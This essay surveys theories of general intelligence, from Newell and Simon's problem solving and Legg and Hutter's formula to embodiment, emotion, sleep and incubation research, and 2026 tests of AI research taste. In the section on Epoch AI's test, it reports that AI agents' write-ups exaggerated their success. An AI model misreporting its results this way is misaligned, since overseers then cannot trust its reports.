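# Does general intelligence need more than problem solving? Bodies, biochemistry and reflection

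## What does it mean to say that intelligence is problem solving?

General intelligence is the ability to learn and perform well across a wide range of unfamiliar tasks. People have it, some other animals have some of it, and engineers have been trying to build machines with it since the 1950s. Many researchers equate it with problem solving, which means finding steps that lead from a given situation to a desired one. Others hold that intelligence also needs a body that senses and acts, emotions, the chemistry of living cells, or reflection, which is thinking about one's own thoughts, methods and goals.

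Humans solve problems, but they also have bodies, biochemistry and the ability to reflect, so the human case alone cannot show which of these intelligence needs. The answer also depends on what "problem solving" covers, and researchers have defined both problem solving and intelligence in several conflicting ways.

### Search through a problem space

The most detailed account of problem solving comes from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of Carnegie Mellon University. In the 1950s they began writing programs that proved theorems in logic, and they later compared such programs, step by step, with people who talked aloud while they worked. *Human Problem Solving*, their review of the theory as it stood in 1970, describes a solver as searching through a space of possible situations, called states. An operator is a move that turns one state into another, and the goal is the state at which the search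 can stop. A heuristic is a rule of thumb for choosing which operator to try next.

*Problem Solving and Cognitive Skill Acquisition* (VanLehn, 1988) illustrates these parts with a puzzle. Three men called Large, Medium and Small want to cross a river. They weigh 200, 120 and 80 pounds, and their boat holds 200 pounds. A state records which bank each man and the boat are on. The only operator is a boat trip, and the weight limit allows four loads: any man alone, or Medium and Small together. There are sixteen combinations of positions, but two are impossible because someone must row the boat, so it cannot be on the opposite bank from all three men.

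Three of the four possible first trips make no progress, because a man who crosses alone has to row straight back. The solution therefore starts with Medium and Small crossing together. Small then brings the boat back, Large crosses, Medium brings the boat back, and Medium and Small cross again, for a total of five trips.

VanLehn gave the puzzle to a nine-year-old girl, "Cathy", and could model her solution with two heuristics (get as many men across as possible, and as much weight) and a general method called means-ends analysis. The solver compares the current state with the goal and picks an operator that would reduce the difference. If something blocks that operator, removing the obstacle becomes a subgoal. After the first trip Cathy wanted to send Large over, noticed that the boat was on the wrong bank, and worked on getting it back. She needed this subgoal because bringing the boat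 back takes a man away from the far bank, and a solver who only ever increased the number of men across would have stopped after one trip.

Anyone could search a space this small by trial and error, but most spaces are far larger. In one of Newell and Simon's puzzles, the solver must replace each letter with a different digit so that DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT is a correct sum, given that D is 5. There are 362,880 ways to assign the other nine digits, yet many people finish in ten minutes or less. They start with the column that leaves the least freedom (5 + 5 makes T zero and carries a 1) and use each answer to narrow the options for the next. The space of possible moves in chess is larger by many orders of magnitude, yet the best human players seldom look at more than a hundred branches of it. Newell and Simon concluded that intelligence is measured by how well the solver uses the structure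 of the problem to avoid searching, not by the amount of searching.

The account explains what happens once a solver has a problem space but not where the space comes from, a gap its inventors admitted. VanLehn also tried the river puzzle on a 60-year-old man, who immediately answered that it would take two trips, since the men weighed 400 pounds in total and 200 pounds could cross per trip. He had treated the puzzle as arithmetic, and he arrived at a space like Cathy's only after the experimenter told him that someone had to row the boat back. Choosing the space can also take most of the effort. Simon and Newell asked how to arrange a knockout tennis tournament for 109 players so as to play the fewest matches. There are too many possible draws to search, but every match eliminates exactly one player, so every draw takes 108 matches. In tasks such as composing a fugue or drawing a pretty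 picture, the solver may not know what would count as finished until the work is half done. By 1970 Simon and Newell had tested their theory in detail on only three kinds of task, all well defined (chess, logic proofs and letter arithmetic).

### The claim that symbols are enough

In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1975) went on to make a much bolder claim. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that holds physical patterns, called symbols, combines them into larger structures, and runs processes that create, copy, change and destroy those structures. A symbol designates an object if, given the symbol, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. How a symbol acquires that connection is the problem of grounding. Some structures designate processes that the system can carry out. An ordinary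 computer with suitable software is a physical symbol system.

Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis is that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Sufficient" means that any large enough symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, including a person, will prove on analysis to be a symbol system. If the sufficiency claim is true, a body, feelings and living chemistry are at most one way to carry out the symbol processing.

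Newell and Simon presented this as a hypothesis that evidence could overturn, and in 1975 the evidence for it was modest. Programs could solve puzzles and play amateur chess, but few performed at an expert's level, and those that had to see, hear or move about fell far short of human performance. The lecture also counted the lack of any equally specific rival theory as support for the hypothesis. That argument is much weaker now, because the most capable AI systems are large language models, which engineers train mainly to predict text and then usually train further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. These models are neural networks that work by arithmetic on long lists of numbers, and nobody wrote symbols and rules of thought into them. Their success supports the general idea that a digital computer can solve many kinds of problems. But Newell and Simon insisted that their hypothesis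 also specified a particular design, and whether language models fit that design depends on how broadly one defines "symbol".

### A score across all environments

General intelligence requires more than skill at searching one space. If someone changed the rules of chess, the former world champion Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while the chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers had reworked it. Legg and Hutter (2007) give this example in *Universal Intelligence*, where they sought one definition that would apply equally to humans, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots. In words, they define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

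To make this exact they imagined an agent and an environment exchanging signals. The agent sends actions. The environment returns observations, along with a number, the reward, that shows how well things are going. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can, and the total available in any one environment never exceeds 1. Almost any game, exam or practical task fits the scheme. An agent's universal intelligence is then

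$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent, μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count more. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to reward agents for following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

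Suppose only two environments existed. In the simple one, which has a complexity of 3 bits, an agent earns reward by pressing two buttons alternately. The other is a board game with a complexity of 6 bits. (These figures are invented, and real complexities would be much larger.) A specialist agent plays the board game perfectly but almost never works out that it should alternate the buttons, while a generalist does well with the buttons but plays the game poorly.

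| | Weight | Specialist's expected reward | Generalist's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons (K = 3) | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Board game (K = 6) | 1/64 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Weighted total | | 0.028 | 0.105 |

A plain average would give both agents 0.55. Under the formula, the generalist scores nearly four times as high because it learns an easy pattern that the specialist misses. Legg and Hutter ranked Deep Blue below a very simple learning program for this reason.

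The toy case also shows how much the scores depend on the weights. If the two complexities were swapped, the specialist would win by the same margin. K depends on the programming language used to write the shortest program. Legg and Hutter reply that changing the language shifts K by no more than a fixed number of bits, which is small for any reasonable language. But even a small shift matters for short programs, which carry most of the weight. No procedure can compute K exactly, so nobody can calculate an agent's true score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, the source of the weights.

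The formula contains no term for what the agent is made of. In Legg and Hutter's words, it "places no limits on the internal workings of the agent", which could be a program or a person pressing keys. Legg and Hutter decided at the outset that a good definition should not depend on any particular hardware, so this neutrality is a premise of their work and not evidence that bodies and biology do not matter. The definition leaves open whether only living, embodied agents can reach a high score in practice.

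### Learning efficiently, and scoring well on tests

Legg and Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, weighs every possible future in every possible environment and would need unlimited computing power. Newell and Simon, by contrast, had thought of intelligence as the skill of choosing well when time and memory are short. François Chollet, an AI researcher, also made efficiency central in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), he defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how well a system turns limited experience into new skills, allowing for its prior knowledge, the range of tasks it covers, and how far those tasks lie from anything it has met. By this definition, a system that plays a game superbly after a billion practice rounds may have very little intelligence despite its skill.

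In Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. AI systems now score close to the maximum on the original version. *PotARCin* (2026) therefore asks whether a solver that produces the right grid in that version has a rule it can reuse in closely related tasks. The newest version, introduced in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), places the solver in unfamiliar game-like environments and compares the number of moves it needs on first encounter with the number human players need. Moves are the only measure because they can be counted for both people and machines. The critical survey *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a test may end up measuring skill at one class of puzzle, and notes that Chollet's definition does not consider whether a system sets its own goals.

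Psychologists came to general intelligence by studying how people differ. In 1904 Charles Spearman proposed that performance on many kinds of tests depends on a general factor, later called g, and on abilities specific to each test. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, trace later theories from Louis Thurstone's seven separate "primary mental abilities" in 1938 to John Carroll's hierarchy, which included both a general factor and narrower ones. In between, Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid ability, which people use on novel problems, from crystallized ability, which rests on what they have learned. Scores on such tests predict academic success, job performance and how long people live.

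The general factor is less useful for working out what intelligence requires. It summarises how people differ, so it cannot reflect anything that everyone in a study shares. Everyone who sat the tests had a living body and a working metabolism, so a strong correlation between reasoning and vocabulary does not show whether a mind could reason without either. A second problem arises when the subject is a machine. As Legg and Hutter pointed out, IQ testing relies on the assumption that the subject is not just a collection of special-purpose tricks for answering IQ questions, which a computer might be.

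AI researchers have nevertheless borrowed from psychology. *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides AGI into ten equally weighted components, taken from the model of human abilities that grew out of Cattell's and Carroll's work.

### One faculty among ten

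In March 2026, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Shane Legg, published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which treats problem solving as one of ten faculties of general intelligence. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and self-restraint. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that draw on the basic eight. To solve a problem, on this account, a system has to represent it, recall relevant knowledge, break it into subgoals, plan a sequence of actions and carry the plan out.

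The group proposes to give an AI system and a broad sample of adults with at least a secondary education the same tasks, and to report where the system falls in the human range on each faculty. This produces a profile instead of Legg and Hutter's single number, and it compares systems with humans, which Legg and Hutter had tried to avoid. Like Legg and Hutter's measure eighteen years earlier, the framework assesses what a system accomplishes and deliberately ignores how, so a machine could get full marks for perception without eyes or for metacognition without any inner life.

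Burnell and colleagues hypothesise that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties will fail at some tasks that most people manage, but they say the evidence has yet to be gathered. They also think it likely that some aspects of human cognition will be irrelevant to machines. The ten faculties are therefore a good description of what people can do, but a guess about what intelligence in general requires.

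Their framework shows that the slogan "intelligence is problem solving" is ambiguous. Legg and Hutter count nearly everything as a problem, including holding a conversation or finding one's way home. On that definition, memory, perception and self-monitoring are all means of solving problems, and intelligence cannot need anything more. Burnell and colleagues, by contrast, treat problem solving as one activity among several, so intelligence obviously needs more than that. Neither view settles whether a system could be generally intelligent without a body, feelings or living cells.

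### Intelligence, mind and consciousness

Arguments about machines often confuse intelligence, human-like intelligence, having a mind and consciousness. Under every definition above, intelligence depends on what a system can learn and do. Human-like intelligence also has the human pattern of strengths and errors, and perhaps uses human methods. Having a mind means having mental states such as beliefs, desires, perceptions and feelings, at any level of intelligence. Consciousness is the presence of experience, such as what it feels like to see red or have a toothache. A person in a confused dream is conscious but may not be solving any problem. Deep Blue solved chess problems, but hardly anyone thinks it felt pleasure when it won.

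How humans achieve something does not settle what any system would need to achieve it, though the two are easy to confuse, even in careful work. Pothos and Widdows conclude that the most distinctive human achievements, such as symphonies and scientific theories, rest on language together with invention, complex inference, self-awareness and embodiment, which means having a physical body that senses and acts in the world and whose build shapes how one thinks. They may well be right about how humans came to write symphonies. It does not follow that any system able to write one must have a body, still less that it must have one to prove a theorem.

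"Needs" is also ambiguous. People who work on the puzzle DONALD + GERALD usually write down each digit as they find it, and Simon and Newell noted how much this relieves short-term memory. Philosophers would call the solver's dependence on paper causal if the paper only helps the thinking along, as a good night's sleep does, and constitutive if the written digits are part of the thinking, doing the job that remembered digits would do in someone's head. Taking the paper away would slow the solver down in either case, so the slowing alone cannot show which kind of dependence it is.

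Developmental dependence is a kind of causal dependence in which the cause lies in the past. A woman who learned to count on her fingers may have needed them at four but no longer need them at forty. This distinction is central to interpreting much of the evidence about bodies, because an adult who loses an ability keeps what she learned through it.

All three relations can hold in humans without holding in every intelligent system. Human thinking stops within minutes if the brain gets no oxygen, but that doesn't mean a computer needs oxygen. A strictly necessary condition of intelligence is one that every possible intelligent system must meet, so the human case alone can't establish it.

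### What theories of mind and body imply

Dualism is the view that the mind is distinct from the physical body. René Descartes, its best-known defender, used it in the *Discourse on the Method* (1637) to argue that we could tell a machine built to look like a person from a real person in two ways. First, the machine might utter words, but it could not arrange them to answer whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest person can. Second, it might do some things better than people but would fail at others, because a machine needs a specific arrangement of parts for each action, whereas reason is a "universal instrument" that works in every situation. He thought no machine could in practice have enough parts to deal with everything that happens in life.

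Descartes's argument is about breadth, which Legg and Hutter's formula also measures. Its weak point is the premise that a machine needs a separate part for every action. In the 1930s Alan Turing described a universal machine, a single device that can do what any other computing machine does, given the right instructions on its tape. Modern computers are machines of this kind, and Pothos and Widdows write that chatbots handle language apparently as well as people do. Descartes's test of conversation no longer separates people from machines. A dualist can still appeal to consciousness and say that the machine talks but feels nothing. But dualism doesn't support the view that intelligence needs a body, since Descartes believed that the mind could exist without one.

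The identity theory, which Ullin Place and J. J. C. Smart defended in the 1950s, holds that mental states are states of the brain, much as lightning is an electrical discharge. If being in pain is a certain kind of neural activity, a silicon machine cannot be in pain, though it could still score well on every test of intelligence. The standard objection is that octopuses can presumably feel pain, even though their nervous systems are very unlike ours. This suggests that the same mental state can occur in different physical materials, a claim philosophers call multiple realizability.

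Functionalism takes that claim as its starting point and defines mental states by what they do. Pain, for example, is whatever state typically results from injury and leads to distress and avoidance. Newell and Simon's hypothesis fits with functionalism, which most AI researchers take for granted. On this view no material is necessary in itself, but intelligence could still require a body or a particular chemistry. Some role essential to intelligence may include moving about in the world, or only living cells may be able to fill it. A functionalist would have to accept either conclusion if the evidence supported it.

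Biological naturalism is the view that mind, or consciousness in particular, depends on properties of living matter that running a program does not provide. The philosopher John Searle gave the view its name, and the neuroscientist Anil Seth has developed a related position. Someone who holds this view only about consciousness can agree that a lifeless machine might solve any problem. That view has implications for intelligence only if we add another premise, such as that real understanding must be conscious.

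Enactivism goes furthest in tying thought to life. It holds that a mind is the activity by which a living thing maintains itself and makes sense of its surroundings. A bacterium swimming towards sugar has something at stake, because it will die without food. On this view the body is part of what makes up the mind, and a computer that wins at chess has solved its programmers' problem, because it has none of its own. In Legg and Hutter's scheme, too, the reward comes from outside the agent. An enactivist could accept that a machine scores very highly and still refuse to call it intelligent, but that disagreement would be about what the word means. Enactivism becomes a testable theory of intelligence when its defenders also predict that a system with nothing at stake will fail at tasks that living things manage.

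## What does the mind do besides solving problems?

People daydream, worry, enjoy music and lose interest in things, and none of this looks much like searching for the steps to a goal. Since the 1960s, critics of AI have argued that a theory of problem solving leaves out most of human thought. Some of what it leaves out may not matter for intelligence, but other parts, such as deciding which goal to pursue next, may be essential for any system that has to work without constant instructions.

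### Growth, feeling and many motives

The psychologist Ulric Neisser set out this objection in "The Imitation of Man by Machine" (*Science*, 1963). He named three features of human thought that no existing or planned program had. Human thinking is part of a lifelong process of growth. It begins closely tied to feelings and never entirely loses that tie. And almost everything people do serves several motives at once, even when they believe they are concentrating on one thing.

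Neisser doubted that programmers could add the missing motives later, as Burck (1964) reported in *Will the computer outwit man?*. He thought that the multiplicity of motives was more than a "supplementary heuristic" to attach to a finished problem solver. He accepted that single-minded programs were good enough for technical work, where success is fairly simple to define. But he warned against using them for social, military or moral decisions, which people judge by standards "as subtle and as multiply motivated as human thinking itself". One AI researcher told Burck that a computer could be programmed to do many things, "including acting just as foolishly as any human being". The researcher treated human motives as a hindrance, whereas Neisser thought that good judgement depends on them.

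### Simon's reply

Herbert Simon accepted Neisser's description of the programs of the time, but in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967) he tried to show that a theory of problem solving could include feelings and multiple motives. He assumed that the mind can attend to only a few things at once and that it organises its work as a hierarchy of programs. For example, a program for walking to the 1400 block of a street calls smaller programs for walking one block and crossing an intersection, which in turn call programs for taking single steps. The walker looks single-minded because every step serves the goal at the top of the hierarchy.

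Each program needs a rule for when to stop, and Simon described four. A chess player may stop searching on finding a checkmate, or may settle for any move that wins at least a pawn. Simon called the second rule satisficing, or accepting an option that is good enough. A player may also run out of patience and choose the best move found so far, or become discouraged and give up after a set of methods has failed.

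Because programs stop, the mind can pursue many goals by taking them in turn. Someone who gets thirsty while writing a letter can finish the letter and then have a drink. Simon pointed out that such a queue works only if meeting all the needs takes a small fraction of the available time and each need is felt early enough. Hunger, for instance, has to begin while the body still has enough stored energy to last through the search for food. For needs that recur regularly, such as sleep, a fixed timetable can replace the queue.

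One goal can also combine several motives. Simon's example is a gentleman who dresses for dinner and eats roast beef, properly cooked and legally bought, with a knife and fork. We could describe his goal as satisfying his hunger or, equally, as dining in his dinner jacket. Chess programs already took account of the safety of their pieces, control of the centre and the opponent's freedom to move when choosing a single move. Simon concluded that programs seemed single-minded largely because their programmers had given them oversimplified criteria.

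A queue doesn't work for needs that cannot wait, such as a pedestrian's need to react when a car skids nearby. Simon therefore added an interrupt system, in which one process monitors for urgent needs while the main program runs and can set that program aside when one arises. Three kinds of signal can trigger it: sudden events such as a loud noise, bodily needs that have passed a threshold, and memories that cause anxiety. Simon thought that much of what people call emotion is this system at work. An interruption replaces the current goals with new ones and often arouses the body, and he assumed that this arousal produces the feeling.

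The theory explains why emotion tends to fade with practice. A novice cyclist who tries to hold a conversation keeps breaking off to look at the road. With practice she can talk and keep her balance, so fewer events need to interrupt her. The theory also explains how a useful emotion can become harmful if it persists, because it keeps interrupting the person's response to the original danger. On this theory, other people provoke so much emotion because they are the most active and unpredictable part of human surroundings.

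Simon showed how multiple motives and interruptions could fit into a theory of problem solving, but programs at the time had only rudimentary versions of these mechanisms. He largely set aside the feelings themselves, and he admitted that his theory probably did not cover the intense emotion people may feel when listening to music. In his theory, emotion mainly redirects attention. The neurologist Antonio Damasio later argued that it also helps people choose well between options.

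Neisser's first objection was about growth, which Simon left for another paper. Programs could already learn within narrow limits. Burck describes a checkers program by Arthur Samuel of IBM that remembered past positions, got better at judging new ones, and eventually beat Samuel consistently. Neisser meant a much broader kind of learning, in which everything a person learns can affect later thinking.

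Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer at MIT, later suggested how such growth could lead to great differences in ability. In *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982), he imagined a child spooning sand into a pail. Most children think about filling the pail, but one might happen to get interested in how she is getting better at it. She would then be learning how to learn, and each improvement would speed up the next. Minsky speculated that outstanding creativity may begin with such accidents. He had no data to support this, but it gives a reason to think that growth matters to general intelligence, which is partly the ability to learn.

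### Daydreaming and sleep

In Big Think's *My Problem with AI*, the computer scientist David Gelernter objects that many AI researchers equated thinking with problem solving, although "the mind does much more than solve problems". He says people are still thinking when they get tired at a computer and lean back to look out of the window, or when their minds drift from one association to another before they fall asleep. Dreamers are thinking too, mostly in hallucinated images. Gelernter places these states on a continuous spectrum from sharp analytical reasoning to dreaming, and says that AI has studied only the analytical end.

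This description of the mind is hard to dispute. It is relevant to intelligence if the lower part of the spectrum helps people find solutions. Gelernter defines creativity as the ability to connect things that are not obviously related, and people might make such connections more easily when their attention is loose than when they are concentrating.

Psychologists have tested this idea by giving people a problem, then a break (called an incubation period), then the problem again. In *Inspired by Distraction*, Baird, Smallwood and colleagues (2012) asked 145 people to think of unusual uses for everyday objects. Some then spent a 12-minute break on a demanding memory task, some on an easy task and some resting, while others had no break. When they returned to the same objects, the easy-task group improved by about 40%, while the other groups did not improve. The easy-task group had also reported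 more mind wandering than the demanding-task group. But it did no better than the others on new objects, so the break had not made people more creative in general.

Later studies have not supported the link with mind wandering. *Working Memory Capacity, Mind Wandering, and Creative Cognition* (Smeekens and Kane, 2016) reports three studies in which people were asked during the break whether their thoughts were on the task. How much their minds wandered did not predict how creative they were afterwards. *What Are the Benefits of Mind Wandering to Creativity?* (Murray, Liang and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments that tried to reproduce the 2012 result and found no benefit.

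Breaks seem to help people solve problems a little. Sio and Ormerod (2009) pooled 117 studies in *Does Incubation Enhance Problem Solving?* and found an average benefit of 0.29 standard deviations, which would put a typical person who took a break ahead of about 61% of people who did not. Breaks filled with demanding tasks helped less. Mind-wandering could explain this pattern, but so could rest or forgetting a wrong approach.

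Findings on sleep conflict more sharply. In *Sleep Inspires Insight*, Wagner, Gais and colleagues (2004) gave people a tedious number task with a hidden shortcut. After eight hours of sleep, 59% found the shortcut, compared with 23% after eight hours awake. But in *Sleep Does Not Promote Solving Classical Insight Problems and Magic Tricks*, Schönauer, Brodt and colleagues (2018) gave 77 people insight puzzles to solve and magic tricks to explain, and found that three hours that included sleep helped no more than three hours awake.

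Two studies of naps had conflicting results about which stage of sleep helps. Lacaux and colleagues (2021), in *Sleep Onset Is a Creative Sweet Spot*, used the number task with a 20-minute break. Among people who entered only the lightest stage of sleep, 83% found the shortcut, compared with 30% of those who stayed awake and 14% of those who slept more deeply. Löwe and colleagues (2025) used a different task with a hidden rule, which 86% of the deeper sleepers found, compared with 64% of light sleepers and 56% of people who stayed awake. Neither team could assign people to a stage of sleep, so those who reached a given stage may already have differed from the others. Some people in both studies found the answer without sleeping, so sleep may help but isn't necessary.

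### Finding a problem

In all these experiments, the researchers supplied the problem. Outside the laboratory, people often have to decide for themselves what to work on. In *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, Bruiger (2021) argues that finding and defining worthwhile problems is a different skill from solving them.

In the 1960s the psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi watched 31 male art students in Chicago set themselves a problem. Each student chose from 27 objects on one table, arranged his selection on another and drew the result. Some settled on a composition quickly, while others explored for longer and changed their plans as they drew. The students who handled more objects, examined them more closely and chose more unusual ones tended to make drawings that critics rated as more original. Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi called this exploration problem finding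 in *The Creative Vision* (1976). Follow-ups over nearly two decades found a modest link between problem finding and later success as an artist. But the sample was small, and the students themselves decided how much to explore, so a trait such as devotion to art might explain both the exploration and the success.

Minsky rejected the suggestion that machines might solve problems but never invent them. He argued that solving a really hard problem means breaking it into other problems, so any system that can do this can already pose new ones. Cathy, the girl in VanLehn's study, posed a new problem when she treated getting the boat back as a separate task. But returning the boat mattered only because it would help the men across. The art students had no larger puzzle they could use to work out the right still life to draw.

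Choosing a problem can itself be a problem in Newell and Simon's sense, provided that the chooser has some way to compare the options. A biologist looking for a project might list a dozen questions and ask which would matter most if answered, which she could finish in three years, and which her rivals have overlooked. She is searching with several criteria, and she can stop when she finds a question that is good enough. Her criteria may come from an earlier choice, such as the decision to become a biologist, but the chain of choices has to start somewhere. Problem solving can therefore account for most of how she chooses a problem, but it cannot supply her first goal, which she simply wants because of her biology or upbringing. A machine's first goal could come from its training or instructions.

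### How well AI systems choose research

AI researchers call the ability to choose promising questions and experiments "research taste". *TastyBench*, a proposal for measuring it, distinguishes strategic taste (choosing which problem to work on) from tactical taste (choosing how to approach it). Three tests of research taste published between August and October 2026 produced very different results, partly because they measured different things.

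Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured tactical taste in *TasteVal*. They set eight research problems, on subjects such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The AI system under test proposed an experiment, a separate AI agent wrote the code and ran it, and the system used the results to plan the next one. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one specialised AI chip. At least two of 24 human experts worked on each problem under the same limits, and the best expert attempt became the standard. A system that took 10 hours of chip time to match what the expert achieved in 20 would score 2.

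The best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It was therefore more efficient than the best expert attempts, though how much more is uncertain. Leading models' scores on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, had doubled only about every 14.6 months. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked results, so the test may overstate how well AI systems would do in research where feedback is slower and results are harder to check.

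In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested something closer to strategic taste by asking models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimated that other researchers would agree with those judgments on 77% of pairs. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agentic tasks.

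This test compares opinions, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which would succeed. Agreement among the researchers was only 53% before they discussed the proposals in pairs. It was 77% on selected pairs of proposals that had clearly different scores and that the researchers had judged confidently after discussion. A model could disagree with the researchers and be right, but the test gives no evidence that any did. Each model's score also has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

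The research group Epoch AI tested whether AI agents could invent something from start to finish. It asked them to devise a training method as good as a recent human one, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The models had not seen the paper that introduced the human method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempt achieved only 15% of the human method's gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents' write-ups also exaggerated their success. However, the test compared the agents with one published success, which many human researchers might also have failed to match.

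The AI systems did well in TasteVal and badly in Epoch's test. Feedback alone cannot explain the difference, because they could learn from experiments in both. Part of the reason may be that Opus 5.5 is newer than the model that achieved Epoch's best result. Another likely reason is that a series of well-chosen improvements can earn a high score in TasteVal, while Epoch's target required a large advance in method.

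None of the three tests required a system to decide what was worth investigating. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) notes that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. This may be as much because people want to keep control as because of any weakness in the systems. AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics, but people posed those problems.

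Some systems also have trouble recognising the problem they have been given. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants. This is one commentator's view, but it fits Neisser's warning about subtle criteria. Requests usually come with unstated conditions. A diner who orders roast beef, for example, does not say that it should be cooked.

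### Which of these activities does intelligence need?

Bruiger gives the ability to be happy as an example of something other than problem solving. It is not intelligence either, because a cheerful person and a gloomy one may be equally good at learning and at unfamiliar tasks. The same is true of enjoying a view or being moved by music. These experiences belong in any full account of the human mind, but a machine could lack them all and still perform well. Drifting thought is a less clear case because it may sometimes help people find solutions, though a machine might get the same benefit by deliberately testing unlikely combinations of ideas.

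Managing several goals is different, because it affects what a system can achieve. A robot that could solve any puzzle but never stopped working on the first one would be useless in a kitchen. Simon argues that people need a queue because they can't attend to many things at once, so a machine that runs many processes in parallel may have less need for one. It would still have to divide limited resources, such as a single pair of arms or a budget, among its goals. It would also need a way to respond to emergencies, though in Simon's theory the interruption provides this and the feeling comes afterwards.

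General intelligence probably also requires formulating problems, since an unfamiliar task seldom comes with its states and operators already listed. It certainly requires learning, though a machine doesn't need a human childhood to learn. Choosing one's own ultimate goals is harder to justify as a requirement, because a system that took every goal from someone else could still learn and perform well across a wide range of tasks.

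## How could anyone tell which features of living minds intelligence needs?

Until recently, everything people called intelligent was an animal. Animals all have bodies, living cells, needs and an evolutionary history, so nobody could observe intelligence without these other features. Researchers had a sample of one for human-level general intelligence, as Bakshi observed in *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026).

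Flight used to pose a similar problem. Someone who had only seen birds fly couldn't tell whether flight requires feathers, hollow bones or flapping. It requires none of them, since bats fly without feathers, insects fly without bones, and gliders don't flap. These all have wings that generate lift, an upward force from the air moving past. But wings aren't necessary either, since a hot-air balloon floats and a rocket pushes itself up. Anything that stays up needs a force that balances its weight. We know this from a theory of forces, not just from comparing things that fly. No theory of intelligence is as well established, so researchers have to rely mostly on comparisons.

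### Four ways to separate the features

Doctors can study people who have lost a feature through illness or injury. If a patient can no longer move but still reasons well, this dissociation suggests that reasoning doesn't need movement. But adults keep what they learned through an ability they later lose, so people born without it are better evidence about whether reasoning needs it to develop. Patients also rarely lose everything that a theory counts as bodily. Someone who cannot move may still feel hunger and pain, and no patient can think without living cells. If reasoning also gets worse, the cause is often unclear, because one injury can damage two unrelated systems that lie close together in the brain.

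Biologists can compare species that evolved intelligence separately. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system. Octopuses can learn to open jars, although more than half of their neurons are in their arms and most of them live alone and die within a few years. This suggests that an animal can solve such problems without a centralised brain like ours, a long childhood or a complex social life. Crows are more closely related to us, but the lines that led to birds and mammals split more than 300 million years ago. Crows lack the six-layered cortex that people once thought essential for advanced thinking, yet New Caledonian crows make hooked tools from twigs to pull insects out of holes.

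These comparisons can show that a feature is unnecessary only for the level of intelligence reached by an animal that lacks it. Octopuses are solitary and can open jars, but that isn't evidence that a solitary animal could learn algebra. A feature that all clever animals share might be necessary, but they might also share it because they inherited it from a common ancestor or because they all have to find food. Every animal has a body and a metabolism, so comparing animals can't show whether intelligence needs either.

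Engineers can test whether intelligence needs a feature by building a system without it. If the system is intelligent, intelligence doesn't require that feature. If it fails, the result is much less informative, because the engineers may have left out something else or used a poor design. A success can also depend on the missing feature indirectly. Language models have no bodies, for example, but they learned from text written by people with bodies. Their abilities could show that a system can think without its own body, but would leave open whether thinking could have begun without any bodies.

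The remaining method is to copy a brain at different levels of detail. One copy might simulate individual molecules, another only the electrical activity of neurons, and a third only which neurons connect and how often they fire. If the crudest copy reasoned as well as the original, reasoning wouldn't need the chemistry that the copy leaves out. If it failed, the missing chemistry might be essential or the copy might be inaccurate. Even an accurate result would apply only to brains built like ours, since a different design might not need the same details. Nobody has copied a whole human brain at any of these levels.

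### When does a counterexample count?

A single intelligent system without a body would refute the claim that intelligence needs one, although no number of intelligent animals with bodies could prove it. But both sides would first have to agree that the system is intelligent and has no body. A defender of the claim can deny either point, for instance by saying that the system only imitates intelligence or that its computers and sensors are its body.

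Such replies may be correct, but they can also make a claim true by definition. Suppose a machine learns chemistry, runs a business and proves new theorems, and a critic says that it isn't intelligent because it has no body. Nothing the machine does could change the critic's mind, because the claim is now a rule about how to use the word "intelligent" rather than a prediction about what machines can do. The same can happen on the other side. If a researcher defines intelligence as a high score on a written exam, a body is necessary for intelligence only if it is necessary for getting that score.

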